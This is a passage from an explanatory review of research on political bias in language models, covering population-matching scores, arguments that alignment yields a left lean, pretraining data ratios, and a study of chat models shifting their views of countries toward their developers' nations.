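Santurkar and colleagues warn developers not to treat their score as a target, because a perfect match with a population would include its prejudices, and no single set of answers can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. It would also be strange for a chatbot to support the death penalty in six conversations out of ten because 60% of the public does.

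*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and argues that a left lean follows from the aims of alignment. The results of Fulay and colleagues give this some support, since training for truthfulness alone produced a lean. But they do not show that the left-leaning statements were truer, and many political disagreements are about priorities, which facts alone can't settle. Developers who reject matching still have to choose some other standard. Gârbacea argues that every way of combining preferences favours some values over others, drawing on Arrow's proof that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Gârbacea also points out that the theorem concerns rankings and does not strictly apply to reward models.

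A model can also predict what a population thinks when its own default answers differ. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 predicted how groups' survey answers differed from the national figure. They scored 79–83% on the direction of 382 differences, with half credit when they predicted no difference. Someone who wants to know what rural voters think can therefore ask the model for their view. This weakens the case for making the model's default opinions match everyone's, though the defaults still matter when nobody asks whose view an answer represents.

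### Whether the lean comes from pretraining

If models leaned left before tuning, raters are not the original source of that lean. Ceron and colleagues found an average of about three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the datasets they examined. For OLMo 3, the ratio was about 2 to 1 in the pretraining data, about 6 to 1 in the fine-tuning data and 4.5 to 1 in the DPO data. Later training may therefore have strengthened a lean the model already had.

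Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that models' bias for or against countries comes almost entirely from the training that follows pretraining. They asked the base and chat versions of seven models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented dispute, and then which had acted less justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference for or against China, but the chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven models, the chat version had moved in the direction associated with its developer's country. Western models became less favourable to China, and most Chinese models became more favourable to it.

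Six out of seven could easily happen by chance (p = 0.125), and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. The study also doesn't show who the humans in its title are, because the chat versions had been through both fine-tuning and preference tuning. But Qwen's change is too large to dismiss, and it rules out the idea that a model simply repeats the national bias of its pretraining text.

The main uncertainty is whether a base model's neutral answers mean it has no lean. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites two studies that found surveys unsuitable for base models, in one case because the answers varied too much with the wording. Inconsistent answers average out near neutral even when the model has absorbed a strong lean. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) accepts that this could make neutral post-training look biased. It also suggests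 that raters could add a lean they don't share by choosing the answers they think their employer wants.
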